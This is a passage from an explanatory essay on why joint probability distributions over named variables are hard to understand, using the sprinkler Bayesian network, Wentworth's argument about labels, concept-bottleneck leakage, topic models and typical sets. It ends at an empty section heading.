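# Why joint probability distributions over many labelled variables are hard to understand

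## What a joint distribution is and what it would mean to understand one

A joint probability distribution gives the probability of every combination of values that a set of variables can take. Two true-or-false variables, such as "it rained last night" and "the sprinkler was on", have four combinations. Working models have many more variables. *Structure Learning and Parameter Estimation for Graphical Models* (Shpak, 2023) describes one model for diagnosing liver disorders and others for gene regulation, where the genes alone can number in the tens of thousands.

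People who build such models usually name each variable in plain words, which makes the models look readable. Shpak lists ease of interpretation and communication among the models' advantages, which is a common view. It is harder to say how much of this ease comes from the names, and asking that question properly requires some vocabulary and a small example.

### Variables, configurations and probabilities

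A random variable is a quantity whose value someone is unsure of. Di Guardia, Ehrhard and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Networks and Proof-Nets*, treat it as a name for a proposition, such as "Wet", together with the values it can take, here true and false. A variable can be called random even if nothing in the world happens by chance. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, imagines a single outcome and a person who doesn't know which one it is, and uses probabilities to describe that person's lack of information.

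A configuration assigns one value to every variable; for example, it is raining and the sprinkler is on. The joint distribution gives each configuration a probability between 0 and 1, and the probabilities add up to 1. Here is an invented example for nights in a garden.

| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Sprinkler off | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

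The four inner numbers are the joint distribution. The totals in the margins are marginal probabilities. The probability of rain, for example, is the sum of the probabilities of all configurations in which it rains, whether the sprinkler is on or off. Peharz describes this summing as a kind of forgetting, since it discards the information about the other variable.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is known. It equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of the known one. The sprinkler is on in 0.25 of all nights, and in 0.05 of all nights it is on and it rains, so the probability of rain given that the sprinkler is on is 0.05/0.25, or 0.20. Any question about what to believe after an observation can be answered with a sequence of sums and divisions like these.

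The marginals do not determine the joint distribution, a point that *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes in general form. Changing the top left cell from 0.05 to 0.0875, and adjusting the other three cells to keep the totals at 0.25 and 0.35, gives a different joint distribution with the same marginals. In this new distribution sprinkler and rain are independent, because 0.0875 is 0.25 × 0.35, so learning about either one does not change the probability of the other. In the original table they are dependent, because learning that the sprinkler is on lowers the probability of rain from 0.35 to 0.20.

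The season could explain why the sprinkler and rain are dependent. Suppose the town has dry summers and wet winters, each lasting half the year. In summer the sprinkler runs on 40% of nights and it rains on 10%. In winter the sprinkler runs on 10% and it rains on 60%. Suppose also that the two are independent within each season, so both happen on 4% of summer nights (0.4 × 0.1) and 6% of winter nights (0.1 × 0.6). Averaging the two seasons gives exactly the table above. The sprinkler and rain are dependent in that table because a night when the sprinkler runs is more likely to be in summer, when rain is less likely.

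Sprinkler and rain are then conditionally independent given the season. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that once the value of a third variable is known, learning one of the two adds no information about the other. In symbols, P(sprinkler, rain | season) = P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season), where the bar means "given".

If the garden diary doesn't include the season, a modeller could still add it to the model to account for the pattern. The season would then be a latent variable, one that nobody observes directly.

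### The sprinkler network

The garden comes from a standard example in the field. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 2011), an encyclopedia entry first written in 1997, uses five variables: the season, whether it rains, whether the sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet, and whether it is slippery. The entry traces Bayesian networks to work on reading comprehension in the late 1970s, which had to combine what a reader expects with what the eye sees.

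A Bayesian network defines a joint distribution using a graph of arrows between variables, without cycles, and one table per variable. In this network, arrows run from season to both sprinkler and rain, from each of those to wet pavement, and from wet pavement to slippery pavement. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. Its table, called a conditional probability table, gives its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values.

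The season is reduced to summer and winter, so all five variables are binary and each row needs only one number. For example, if the pavement is wet with probability 0.90, it is dry with probability 0.10. The numbers are invented.

| Event | Parents' values | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Season is summer | no parents | 0.50 |
| Sprinkler on | summer | 0.40 |
| Sprinkler on | winter | 0.10 |
| Rain | summer | 0.10 |
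| Rain | winter | 0.60 |
| Pavement wet | sprinkler on, rain | 0.98 |
| Pavement wet | sprinkler on, no rain | 0.90 |
| Pavement wet | sprinkler off, rain | 0.90 |
| Pavement wet | sprinkler off, no rain | 0.02 |
| Pavement slippery | wet | 0.70 |
| Pavement slippery | dry | 0.05 |

To get the probability of a configuration, take one number from each variable's table and multiply:

P(season, sprinkler, rain, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

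This product is the network's factorisation. A summer night with the sprinkler on, no rain, and a pavement both wet and slippery has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.113.

Five binary variables have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 configurations. A full table needs 31 free numbers, since the probabilities must sum to 1. The network needs 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11, one for each row above. The gap widens fast as variables are added.

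The saving depends on assuming that certain arrows are missing. There is no arrow from season to slippery pavement, so the season can affect slipperiness only through wetness. Pearl and Russell (2010) note in their handbook chapter *Bayesian Networks* that one could draw that arrow if freezing were a possibility. In a town with icy winters, eleven numbers would be too few to give the right distribution, whatever their values.

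Another advantage of the short tables over the long one is that a person can fill them in. Shpak observes that nobody could get the full set of numbers out of a human expert, partly because most of them would be tiny probabilities of events that people cannot sensibly think about. In this garden, for example, the probability of a summer night with the sprinkler on, rain, and a pavement that is dry yet slippery is 0.00002. Nobody has a feel for that number, but plenty of people could say how often it rains in summer, which is the kind of number the short tables contain.

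An undirected model, or Markov network, has no arrows. It multiplies together factors, which are non-negative numbers attached to small groups of variables, and divides the product by a normalising constant, the sum of the products over all configurations. *Graphical Models in a Nutshell*, by Koller, Friedman and colleagues, gives an example with four patients who may have tuberculosis and whose contacts form a ring. Each patient has a factor of 0.2 for infected and 100 for uninfected. Each pair in contact has a factor of 2 if both are uninfected, 1 if both are infected and 0.5 if they differ. As the paper warns, these factors are neither probabilities nor conditional probabilities. A patient's own factors are in the ratio 1 to 500, but the probability that a given patient is infected, calculated over all sixteen configurations, is about 1 in 8,000, because the contact factors lower it.

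### Five things that understanding can mean

Someone who claims to understand the sprinkler network might mean any of several things. These are easy to confuse here because a person can achieve all of them for this network.

The most modest kind of understanding is reference, which means knowing what each variable stands for. "Sprinkler" is true when the garden sprinkler is on and false when it is off. A person can know this for all five variables before seeing any arrows or numbers.

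Next is lookup, which means finding a stored number and reading it correctly. The entry 0.90 in the seventh row is the probability that the pavement is wet on a night when the sprinkler is on and no rain falls. Reading it correctly includes not mistaking it for the overall probability that the pavement is wet, which is 0.508 and has to be calculated because it isn't in the tables. In an undirected model, lookup may yield very little, since a stored number can be a factor such as 2, which isn't a probability.

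Prediction is the ability to answer a new question, at least roughly, when the answer is not among the stored numbers. We can ask how probable each of the five variables is when each of the other four is known to be true, known to be false, or unknown. That makes 5 × 3⁴ = 405 questions, compared with eleven stored numbers, although some of the questions share an answer because of the independences.

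Pearl and Russell work through the form of one of them: how probable is it that the sprinkler is on, given that the pavement is slippery? Written out in full, their formula has eight products above the line and sixteen below. The small table of sprinkler and rain shortens the work:

1. Multiply its four cells by the matching probabilities of a wet pavement. The results are 0.049 (sprinkler and rain), 0.180 (sprinkler only), 0.270 (rain only) and 0.009 (neither). They add up to 0.508.
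2. The sprinkler is on and the pavement wet in 0.049 + 0.180 = 0.229 of nights. The sprinkler is on and the pavement dry in the remaining 0.021 of the sprinkler's 0.25.
3. Bring in slipperiness. Sprinkler on and pavement slippery: 0.229 × 0.70 + 0.021 × 0.05 = 0.161. Pavement slippery at all: 0.508 × 0.70 + 0.492 × 0.05 = 0.380.
4. Divide, and the answer is 0.42.

Learning that the pavement is slippery raises the probability that the sprinkler was on from 0.25 to 0.42. Most people would have guessed the direction without any arithmetic, and many would also have guessed that rain is still the more likely cause (its probability rises from 0.35 to 0.59). Guessing like this counts as understanding in this sense if the guesses are reliably right, even on questions where common sense disagrees with the tables.

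A person might instead want a summary, a short statement that is true of the whole distribution. A summary of the garden model could be "In summer the water comes mostly from the sprinkler and in winter mostly from rain, either will nearly always wet the pavement, and the pavement is usually slippery when wet and rarely when dry." This sentence replaces eleven numbers, and someone who had only the sentence could still get the direction of most answers right. Reciting the tables would be true but no shorter than the model. "Water makes pavements slippery" is shorter than the summary, but it leaves out the season and both sources of water.

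Even here, a summary can miss something worth knowing. The pavement is slippery on 33% of summer nights and 43% of winter nights. This difference is smaller than the rainfall would suggest because the sprinkler partly replaces rain as a cause of wet pavement in summer. No single row of the tables contains this fact, which depends on all of them together.

Finally, understanding a joint distribution includes being able to explain why an answer comes out as it does. The probability that the sprinkler is on, given that the pavement is slippery, is 0.42. Slipperiness is strong evidence of water, and it raises the probability of a wet pavement from 0.51 to 0.94. The sprinkler is on in 45% of the nights when the pavement is wet and in 4% of those when it is dry. Weighting these figures by 0.94 and 0.06 gives about 0.42. The answer is no higher because rain accounts for so many of the wet nights.

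If we then learn that it rained, the probability that the sprinkler ran drops from 0.42 to 0.15. Part of this drop is explaining away, where learning that one cause is present lowers the probability of another cause of the same observed effect. The rest arises because rain is also a sign of winter, when the sprinkler seldom runs. Holding the season fixed isolates explaining away. On a summer night, the probability that the sprinkler runs starts at 0.40, rises to 0.85 when we learn that the pavement is wet, and falls to 0.42 when we learn that it rained. *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* (Murphy, 1998) reports a similar fall, from 0.43 to 0.19, in a four-variable version of the garden with cloudy weather in the role of the season. Cloudiness is also unobserved there, so the fall mixes both effects.

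A correct calculation does not settle what counts as a good explanation. Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, compared four formal accounts of explanation, which differ on what an explanation should contain. In one, an explanation gives the most probable combination of values for all the unobserved variables. For a slippery pavement, the explanation is that it is winter, it rained, the sprinkler was off and the pavement was wet. Another allows a partial hypothesis, and ranks hypotheses higher if they make the observation much more probable than their rivals do. Its explanation could be just that the pavement was wet, since slipperiness is fourteen times as probable on a wet pavement as on a dry one. Both explanations fit the same eleven numbers, and on a network this small a person can offer both and let the listener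 choose.

### What labels supply

The thesis to test is that labels identify what the variables refer to but are not enough on their own for lookup, prediction, summary or explanation. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* uses this same garden to argue that the mathematics makes no use of the names. If the thesis is right, something else must make the sprinkler network easy to understand. The obvious candidates are that it has five variables, that none has more than two parents, and that every reader already knows how rain and pavements behave.

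Labels help. Without them, nobody could tell what the number in the seventh row described, and a prediction about an unnamed variable would be of little use. The question is what else a person needs to understand the distribution, and whether they can still get it when there are hundreds of variables. Practitioners have already run into this difficulty. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021) attribute part of the interest in Bayesian networks in medicine to their "apparent transparency", but concede in the next sentence that the networks' inferences are hard to explain.

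In machine learning, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) draws a similar distinction between simulatability and decomposability. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation behind an output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The distinction is still used to sort models, as in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026).

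Reference and lookup belong with decomposability. Prediction is close to simulatability, although a person may predict well by a rule of thumb without stepping through the calculation. Summary has no clear counterpart in Lipton's scheme. Explanation is closer to what Lipton calls post-hoc interpretation, which can be useful without showing how the model works.

Lipton also notes that simulatability might refer to either the size of the model or the work needed to get an answer. A decision tree can be huge even when the path to any one answer is short. A Bayesian network's tables can fit on a page, yet getting an answer from them can require adding up an enormous number of terms. Peharz says such models may be easy to represent but "hard to run".

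Simple parts do not necessarily make a model simulatable. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that if a model has enough rules, nobody can work out its decision by thought alone, however simple each rule is. Lipton suggests that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though each node of the tree may be described in plain English.

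## What a label tells the reader and what it leaves out

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used the sprinkler network to attack a common belief: that probabilistic and causal models are easy to interpret and neural networks are not. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* he argues that much of the apparent readability comes from the names of the variables. His argument has four steps:

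1. The mathematics of the model makes no use of the labels.
2. Replacing every label with a random string therefore leaves the model's content unchanged.
3. To interpret a model is to connect its internal variables to things in the world.
4. Without the labels, that connection is as hard to make for a probabilistic model as for a neural network. So people understand a labelled graph no better than a neural network.

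### Renaming the garden

Wentworth supports the claim about the mathematics by using the same graph for a second example. The season affects the temperature of a bedroom and how its owner exercises, both of these affect sleep, and sleep affects the next day's work. The eleven numbers from the garden example could be used here too, with "sprinkler on" renamed "bedroom too hot", "rain" "exercised late", "wet" "slept badly" and "slippery" "unproductive day". The arithmetic would be the same, so an unproductive day would raise the probability that the bedroom was too hot from 0.25 to 0.42, just as a slippery pavement did for the sprinkler.

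A label records a variable's connection to the world, but the connection itself depends on where the data comes from. The value of "season" may come from a calendar and the value of "sprinkler" from a sensor on a valve. If a gardener moves the sensor to the neighbour's valve, the variable is still called "sprinkler" but no longer describes the sprinkler in this garden. Labels still matter before the arithmetic starts, because the modeller chose the numbers in the tables with gardens in mind. Anyone who swapped two column names in the data would get wrong answers from correct calculations.

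Whether replacing the labels with random strings changes a model's content depends on what counts as content. Wentworth is right about the joint distribution, because the network still gives the same answers to all 405 questions when its variables are renamed V1 to V5. But one reader of the post objected that a model without labels is a model of an unknown process, not a garden. This reader is right that nobody learns anything about sprinklers from the statement that V2 has probability 0.42 given V5.

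After the renaming, a reader can still understand the relationships that don't depend on the variables' names. The tables show that V4 is nearly always true if V2 or V3 is, and the graph shows that V1 has no bearing on V5 once V4 is known.

Wentworth defines interpretation more narrowly than many people do. His example of success is finding a neuron, one of the small computing units in a neural network, that robustly responds to trees. Others want to follow how the parts of a system combine to produce an output, or to predict where it will fail. One commenter imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels, and called it interpretable because anyone who reads its code can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth disagreed because the detector responds to green, so the interpretation "tree" is false.

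The two could agree on every fact about the detector, so their disagreement is partly about a word. It matters here because Wentworth's definition covers only reference, the least demanding of the five kinds of understanding. If he is right, a label does not guarantee even reference. His argument leaves open whether a reader who had that guarantee would understand the model.

### Who fixes what a variable refers to

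People who build a model by hand decide what its variables refer to. The person who drew the garden network chose a variable for rain and filled in its table to match. No one decides what a neuron in a neural network refers to. Training sets its weights, and researchers try to work out afterwards what it responds to.

Wentworth answered with the example of ordinary software. Programmers name the variables in a large program, but what a variable holds can still differ from what its name describes. For example, a variable called "customers" may still count people who closed their accounts years ago. Many common bugs are of this kind. He added that the problem is much worse in systems of the same size that a computer generates from data.

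Critics took this as a concession because, if true, it means that hand-built models are easier to interpret and that a programmer's mistake is easier to correct than a label produced by an opaque process. Wentworth replied that the comparison has to be between systems that do the same job. Nobody can write by hand a model that does what a large neural network does. A probabilistic model of equal ability would have to learn its structure from data, so no builder would have decided what its variables mean.

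That reply defends the argument only for very large models. A later reviewer of *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* considers its point true and important but its title too strong. The reviewer thinks a probabilistic model with five unlabelled parameters is obviously more interpretable than a neural network with 5,000 that does the same work, whatever one thinks about models with trillions. The owner of a five-variable garden model can also go outside and look at the valve. The claim that the two kinds of model are equally interpretable therefore fails for small models, but in a model of any size, a variable's label is no evidence that the variable behaves as the label suggests.

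### Wishful mnemonics

Wentworth calls the labels "suggestively-named LISP tokens", after the programming language used in much early AI research. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made the same complaint in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), where he coined the term "wishful mnemonics" for names that imply a program does more than anyone has shown. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the central passage, in which McDermott writes that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is, "until proven innocent", begging the question. He advised naming the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

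McDermott also criticized a network of concepts in which a link labelled IS-A joined HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND, and suggested renaming STATE-OF-MIND as G1073. In *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and replaces all three names, leaving G1071(G1072, G1073). Readers can't recover the English names from what remains, so they can't tell whether the expression is about happiness or hamburgers.

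The garden network passes this test better than HAPPINESS does. Without the names, the network still has its eleven numbers and its independences to calculate with, while the statement about happiness has nothing. But a reader can't recover the names from the network either, because hot bedrooms and bad sleep fit the numbers equally well.

Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. Researchers called one benchmark the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and when programs beat the human score on it, headlines announced that machines understood language better than people. Mitchell says the test measured only a very limited version of that ability, and some programs did well on such tests by exploiting statistical shortcuts.

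### Wrong, vague and insufficient labels

McDermott and Wentworth worried mostly about false labels. Falsehood is one of three problems a label can cause for a reader, and each needs a different remedy. The example here is a variable named "fever" in a hospital's diagnostic model, and all the numbers are invented.

A label may be wrong. Suppose a hospital's software fills in a variable labelled "fever" from a box that nurses tick when they give a fever-reducing drug. Many patients take that drug for pain, so the variable records who received the drug rather than who had a fever. Anyone who compared the variable with thermometer readings would find the error.

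A label may be vague enough to fit several different variables. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 100 have a temperature of at least 38.5 °C, and 90 of those have an infection. Another 200 have a temperature between 37.5 and 38.5 °C, and 70 of those have an infection. If "fever" means 38.5 °C or more, the probability of infection given fever is 90/100, or 0.90. If it means 37.5 °C or more, the probability is 160/300, or 0.53. A reader cannot tell from the word alone which variable the model contains, but a written definition solves the problem.

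Even a correct and precise label may not tell the reader how a variable relates to the others. Suppose "fever" means a temperature of 38 °C or more, measured in the ear. In a town of 10,000 people, 200 have a fever, 100 have a broken leg, and 2 have both. The two are independent, because 1% of the people with a fever have a broken leg, the same as in the whole town. If everyone with either complaint goes to the emergency room and nobody else does, 100 of the 298 people there have a broken leg, which is 34%. But only 2 of the 200 with a fever do. Learning that someone in the emergency room has a fever therefore cuts the probability of a broken leg from 34% to 1%, while in the town it changes nothing. "Fever" has the same definition in both places, so no improvement to the label would reveal this difference.

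### Variables that carry more than their names

Researchers have measured how closely variables match their names in concept bottleneck models, a kind of neural network that Koh and colleagues introduced in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the network turns an input, such as an X-ray, into values for named concepts, such as "bone spurs". Another part predicts the severity of arthritis from those values alone. The training data include the true value of every concept, so researchers can compare each variable with the concept it is named after.

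Early experiments found that the variables carried information that did not belong to the named concept, which researchers call leakage. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used 36,369 X-rays and ten medical concepts. They trained models with only one concept in the middle and compared them with an "oracle" that received only the true value of that concept. A model that has to pass everything through one concept should do about as well as the oracle. The table gives the root-mean-square error in predicted severity for the concept with the widest gap and for all ten together.

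| Training method | Tenth concept only | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle with true values | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Joint training adjusts both parts of the network at once, so it favors putting any information that helps predict severity into the concept variable. The jointly trained network reached an error of 0.44, while the lowest error possible from the true concept alone is 0.80. Adding the nine other concepts barely reduced the network's error, which suggests that the one variable already held most of what the network could extract from the X-ray. The other two methods train the concept part without regard to severity, and their errors stayed much closer to the oracle's. Margeloiu and colleagues also tested several methods for mapping which areas of a bird photograph influenced each variable, and none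 picked out the leg for "leg color". They caution that such methods may not suit these models.

Training the concepts separately does not entirely solve the problem. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on images of handwritten digits to output two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every image of a 4 or 5, so the correct value of both concepts was always "false". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two outputs. The correct concept values would have allowed 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, but the second network reached 69%.

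Each concept variable holds a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between 4s and everything else. Some digits are less like a 4 than others, so small differences in this number carry information about which digit the image shows. The label can therefore be right about every image and still leave out information that the next part of the network uses. Rounding each value to true or false removes most of this detail, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of rounded, meaningless concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the images.

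*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires each variable to predict its concept but not to exclude other information. In the worst case, a variable could encode the whole input and still meet this requirement. The paper proposes adding a penalty that rises when a variable contains more information than its concept can account for.

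A variable can encode information that its label doesn't mention, which is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a variable named "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict that the person is male. Leakage like this doesn't harm the model's performance, so the final scores don't reveal it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor that has only the true concepts.

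Later results suggest that designers can prevent leakage, at least as far as current tests can detect it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrained models after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels no longer matched the pictures. If a model uses only the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy should then fall to chance, which is 10% on one image collection and 1% on the other. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage, while an older design that takes continuous values from its concept layer leaked strongly. The new model also represents how the concepts depend on one another, which brings it close to a joint distribution over labelled variables.

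*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against preventing leakage altogether, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete and a model confined to an incomplete list has to be inaccurate. In one experiment on identifying bird species, a strict model with 22 named concepts was right 47.6% of the time, while a model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed variables was right 73.3% of the time.

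The names in the larger model were about as accurate as in the strict one, and the model used them in much the same way. On average, 4.3 of the five variables that mattered most for a species in the strict model were also in the larger model's top five. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the larger model deserves to be called interpretable if the strict one does. But the 22 names don't account for the extra 26 percentage points, and Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that explanations in terms of the concepts are therefore partial.

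### Topics without a good name

In a concept bottleneck model, the designer chooses the names first. In topic models, which sort large collections of text, the topics are named afterwards. A topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document is a mixture of topics. The model infers the topics from the words in the documents, and a reader then labels each topic based on its most probable words. A topic with "artist", "gallery" and "museum" at the top might get the label "painting".

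Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) whether topics have a meaning that such a label could describe. They shuffled a topic's five most probable words with an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asked people to pick the word that did not belong. In the list "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". If the five real words have nothing obvious in common, people can only guess, and one guess in six will be right.

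The study tested three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid online workers did each task. One topic included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". A reader would naturally label it "politics". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the word that didn't belong, although the model had ranked it among the topic's five most probable words. The label "politics" would have been roughly right, but it would have hidden the model's association of "taxis" with the other words.

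Chang and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the words of documents that were not used to train it. The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, usually predicted best. On one of the two measures of prediction, it scored highest in five of the six combinations of text collection and number of topics. Yet its topics scored worst with the human judges. Across the models, better prediction tended to go with lower agreement between people and model.

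In a second task, people saw the start of a document and four topics, one of which the model gave a low probability for that document. Again, models that predicted better did not match people's judgments better. The match was close for articles on narrow subjects, such as the dance Lindy Hop, and poor for the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

The test itself may partly explain the correlated model's poor result. If two topics are closely related, an intruder from one can seem to belong in the other. People also did worse when the displayed words had many dictionary meanings, which is a problem with the words as much as with the topics. Chang and colleagues still found most of the results good enough to endorse topics as a way to browse a collection. But a topic model is trained to predict words, and the variables that predict them best may not have names in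 a given language. If no name fits a variable, any label a reader chooses for it will be vague or wrong.

### Suppose every label were perfect

Better data, clearer definitions and stricter training can all reduce these faults. Suppose they remove the faults entirely. Every variable has a label that specifies exactly which states of the world give it which value. Someone has checked every label, and no variable carries anything beyond what its label describes. By Wentworth's definition, interpretation is then finished, because every variable is connected to the world.

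Even if the labels are perfect, a reader can't learn from them how the variables depend on each other. Sprinkler and rain can have the same marginals in two gardens but be dependent in one and independent in the other. The labels are the same in both, so nobody could use them to tell the gardens apart. Perfect labels for all five variables would not narrow down the joint distribution's 31 free numbers.

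A label such as "rain" only reminds readers of what they already know, for example that rain wets pavements, and that knowledge may not fit the model. If the garden's owner builds a roof over the pavement, the probability that rain alone wets it might fall from 0.90 to 0.02. The reader's expectation would then be wrong, even though "rain" and "wet" would still be accurate labels. In the models of gene regulation that Shpak describes, most readers would have no expectations. They could know exactly which gene every variable refers to and still be unable to guess whether any one variable makes another more or less probable.

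If a model has thirty true-or-false variables with perfect labels, a reader can say exactly what each of its 1,073,741,824 configurations describes, but not which of them are probable. A label could include some of this missing information, as in "rain, which wets the pavement on 90% of nights when the sprinkler is off", but that adds only one row of a probability table to the name. Adding every row would mean writing out the whole distribution in words, which the reader would then have to understand.

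## How many combinations there are and why no typical case sums them up

Thirty binary variables have over a billion configurations, and each additional variable doubles the number. A full probability table for n binary variables needs 2ⁿ − 1 free numbers. The right-hand column below shows how long a person would take to read them at one per second without a break.

| Variables | Free numbers in the full table | Reading time |
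|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | half a minute |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 12 days |
| 37 | 137,438,953,471 | about 4,400 years |
| 64 | 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 | about 585 billion years |

Di Guardia and colleagues use an example with 64 variables to show why nobody writes such a table out. At eight bytes per number, it would fill about 148 million terabytes. Shpak adds that even with unlimited storage, estimating so many numbers reliably would take an absurd amount of data.

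### How a network shortens the table

In a Bayesian network, the table for a binary variable with k parents needs 2ᵏ numbers, so a network of n binary variables, each with at most d parents, needs at most n × 2ᵈ. For 37 binary variables with no more than three parents each, that is at most 296 numbers, compared with 137 billion for the full joint table.

A network with no missing arrows needs as many numbers as the full joint table. If n binary variables are in order and each has all the earlier ones as parents, their tables need 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 numbers.

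Published networks are usually far from that extreme. The table gives the sizes of six reference networks from the *Bayesian Network Repository*, which accompanies the statistics package bnlearn. The last column is a calculation of how many numbers the full joint probability table would need if every variable had only two values.

| Network | Variables | Arrows | Numbers in the network | Numbers in a full binary table |
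|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIA | 8 | 8 | 18 | 255 |
| ALARM | 37 | 46 | 509 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| MILDEW | 35 | 46 | 540,150 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| ANDES | 223 | 338 | 1,157 | 1.3 × 10⁶⁷ |
| PIGS | 441 | 592 | 5,618 | 5.7 × 10¹³² |
| MUNIN | 1,041 | 1,397 | 80,592 | 2.4 × 10³¹³ |

ALARM is a network for monitoring patients. *bnlearn datasets* (2023) lists three possible values (low, normal and high) for two of its variables, "central venous pressure" and "total peripheral resistance", so the binary figure in the last column is too small for ALARM's real table. MUNIN, a network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders, is much larger, but a person could still read all its numbers in a day.

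The number of variables is a poor guide to the size of the tables. MILDEW has two fewer variables than ALARM and the same number of arrows, but its tables contain about a thousand times as many numbers. Tables also grow with the number of values each variable can take. The table for a three-valued variable with two three-valued parents has nine rows of two numbers, or 18 in all. If all three variables had 30 values, it would have 900 rows of 29 numbers, or 26,100.

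Leonelli (2024), in *bnRep*, a collection of 214 networks from academic papers, writes that Bayesian networks have an "intuitive, transparent structure" that black-box models lack. But Champion and Elkan (2017), in *Visualizing the Consequences of Evidence in Bayesian Networks*, say that users can struggle to find their way around a network of more than about 20 variables, and that the probability table for a variable with more than a couple of parents becomes unwieldy on screen.

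These views are compatible. The graph shows which variables depend directly on which, but in MUNIN a reader has to follow 1,397 arrows to see this. A shorter description also doesn't reduce the number of configurations a reader has to think about, so it is natural to look for a few that could represent them all.

### The most probable configuration

One candidate for a typical case is the most probable configuration. Suppose a machine has 100 named parts, each of which works with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The most probable configuration is the one in which all parts work, because swapping any working part for a failed one divides the probability by nine. But the probability that all parts work is 0.9¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.000027, or once in 38,000 inspections. The expected number of failures is ten, and 76% of inspections find between seven and thirteen.

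This happens because only one configuration has no failures, while very many have about ten. Any particular configuration with ten failures is about 3.5 billion times less probable than "all working", but there are 17.3 trillion such configurations, and their combined probability is 0.13.

MacKay (2003), in the textbook chapter *The Source Coding Theorem*, uses the same numbers for strings of 100 zeros and ones, where each digit is a one with probability 0.1. The chapter's fifteen random samples contain between 7 and 16 ones each. The string of all zeros is not among them, although it is nearly five million times as probable as the most probable of the fifteen.

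Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. A configuration with probability P has an information content of log₂(1/P) bits, so each halving of P adds one bit. "All working" has 15.2 bits and "all failed" has 332.2. Entropy is the average information content, with each configuration weighted by its probability. For this machine it is 0.469 bits per part, or 46.9 bits in total. A uniform distribution over about 130 trillion configurations has the same entropy.

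A typical set contains the configurations whose information content is within a chosen distance of the entropy. With the 29-bit limit from one of MacKay's examples, the machine's typical set contains every configuration with one to nineteen failures, and these hold 99.8% of the probability. The most probable configuration is excluded because its information content is 15.2 bits, which is more than 29 bits below the entropy of 46.9 bits.

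Members of the typical set differ considerably, and MacKay warns against assuming that they are about equally probable. Within the set, a configuration with seven failures is 531,441 times as probable as one with thirteen.

A longer list of cases would not help much, because even the million most probable configurations of the machine cover only 1.1% of the probability. Shannon's source coding theorem shows that this problem is general. For a large number N of independent variables that each have entropy H, a list needs roughly 2^(NH) configurations to cover a fixed share of the probability. The exponent is nearly the same whether that share is 1% or 99%.

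The rule that each part fails one time in ten, independently of the rest, does summarize the machine well. But it is a rule rather than a typical case, and it works only because the parts are independent. If all 100 parts instead ran on one power supply that was out 10% of the time, and nothing else ever went wrong, each part would still work with probability 0.9 and the expected number of failures would still be ten. But all the parts would work together 90% of the time and fail together the other 10%, so exactly ten failures would never occur. The entropy would fall from 46.9 bits to 0.469 bits. Knowing the name and failure rate of every part is therefore not enough to tell the two machines apart.

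### The likeliest value of each variable

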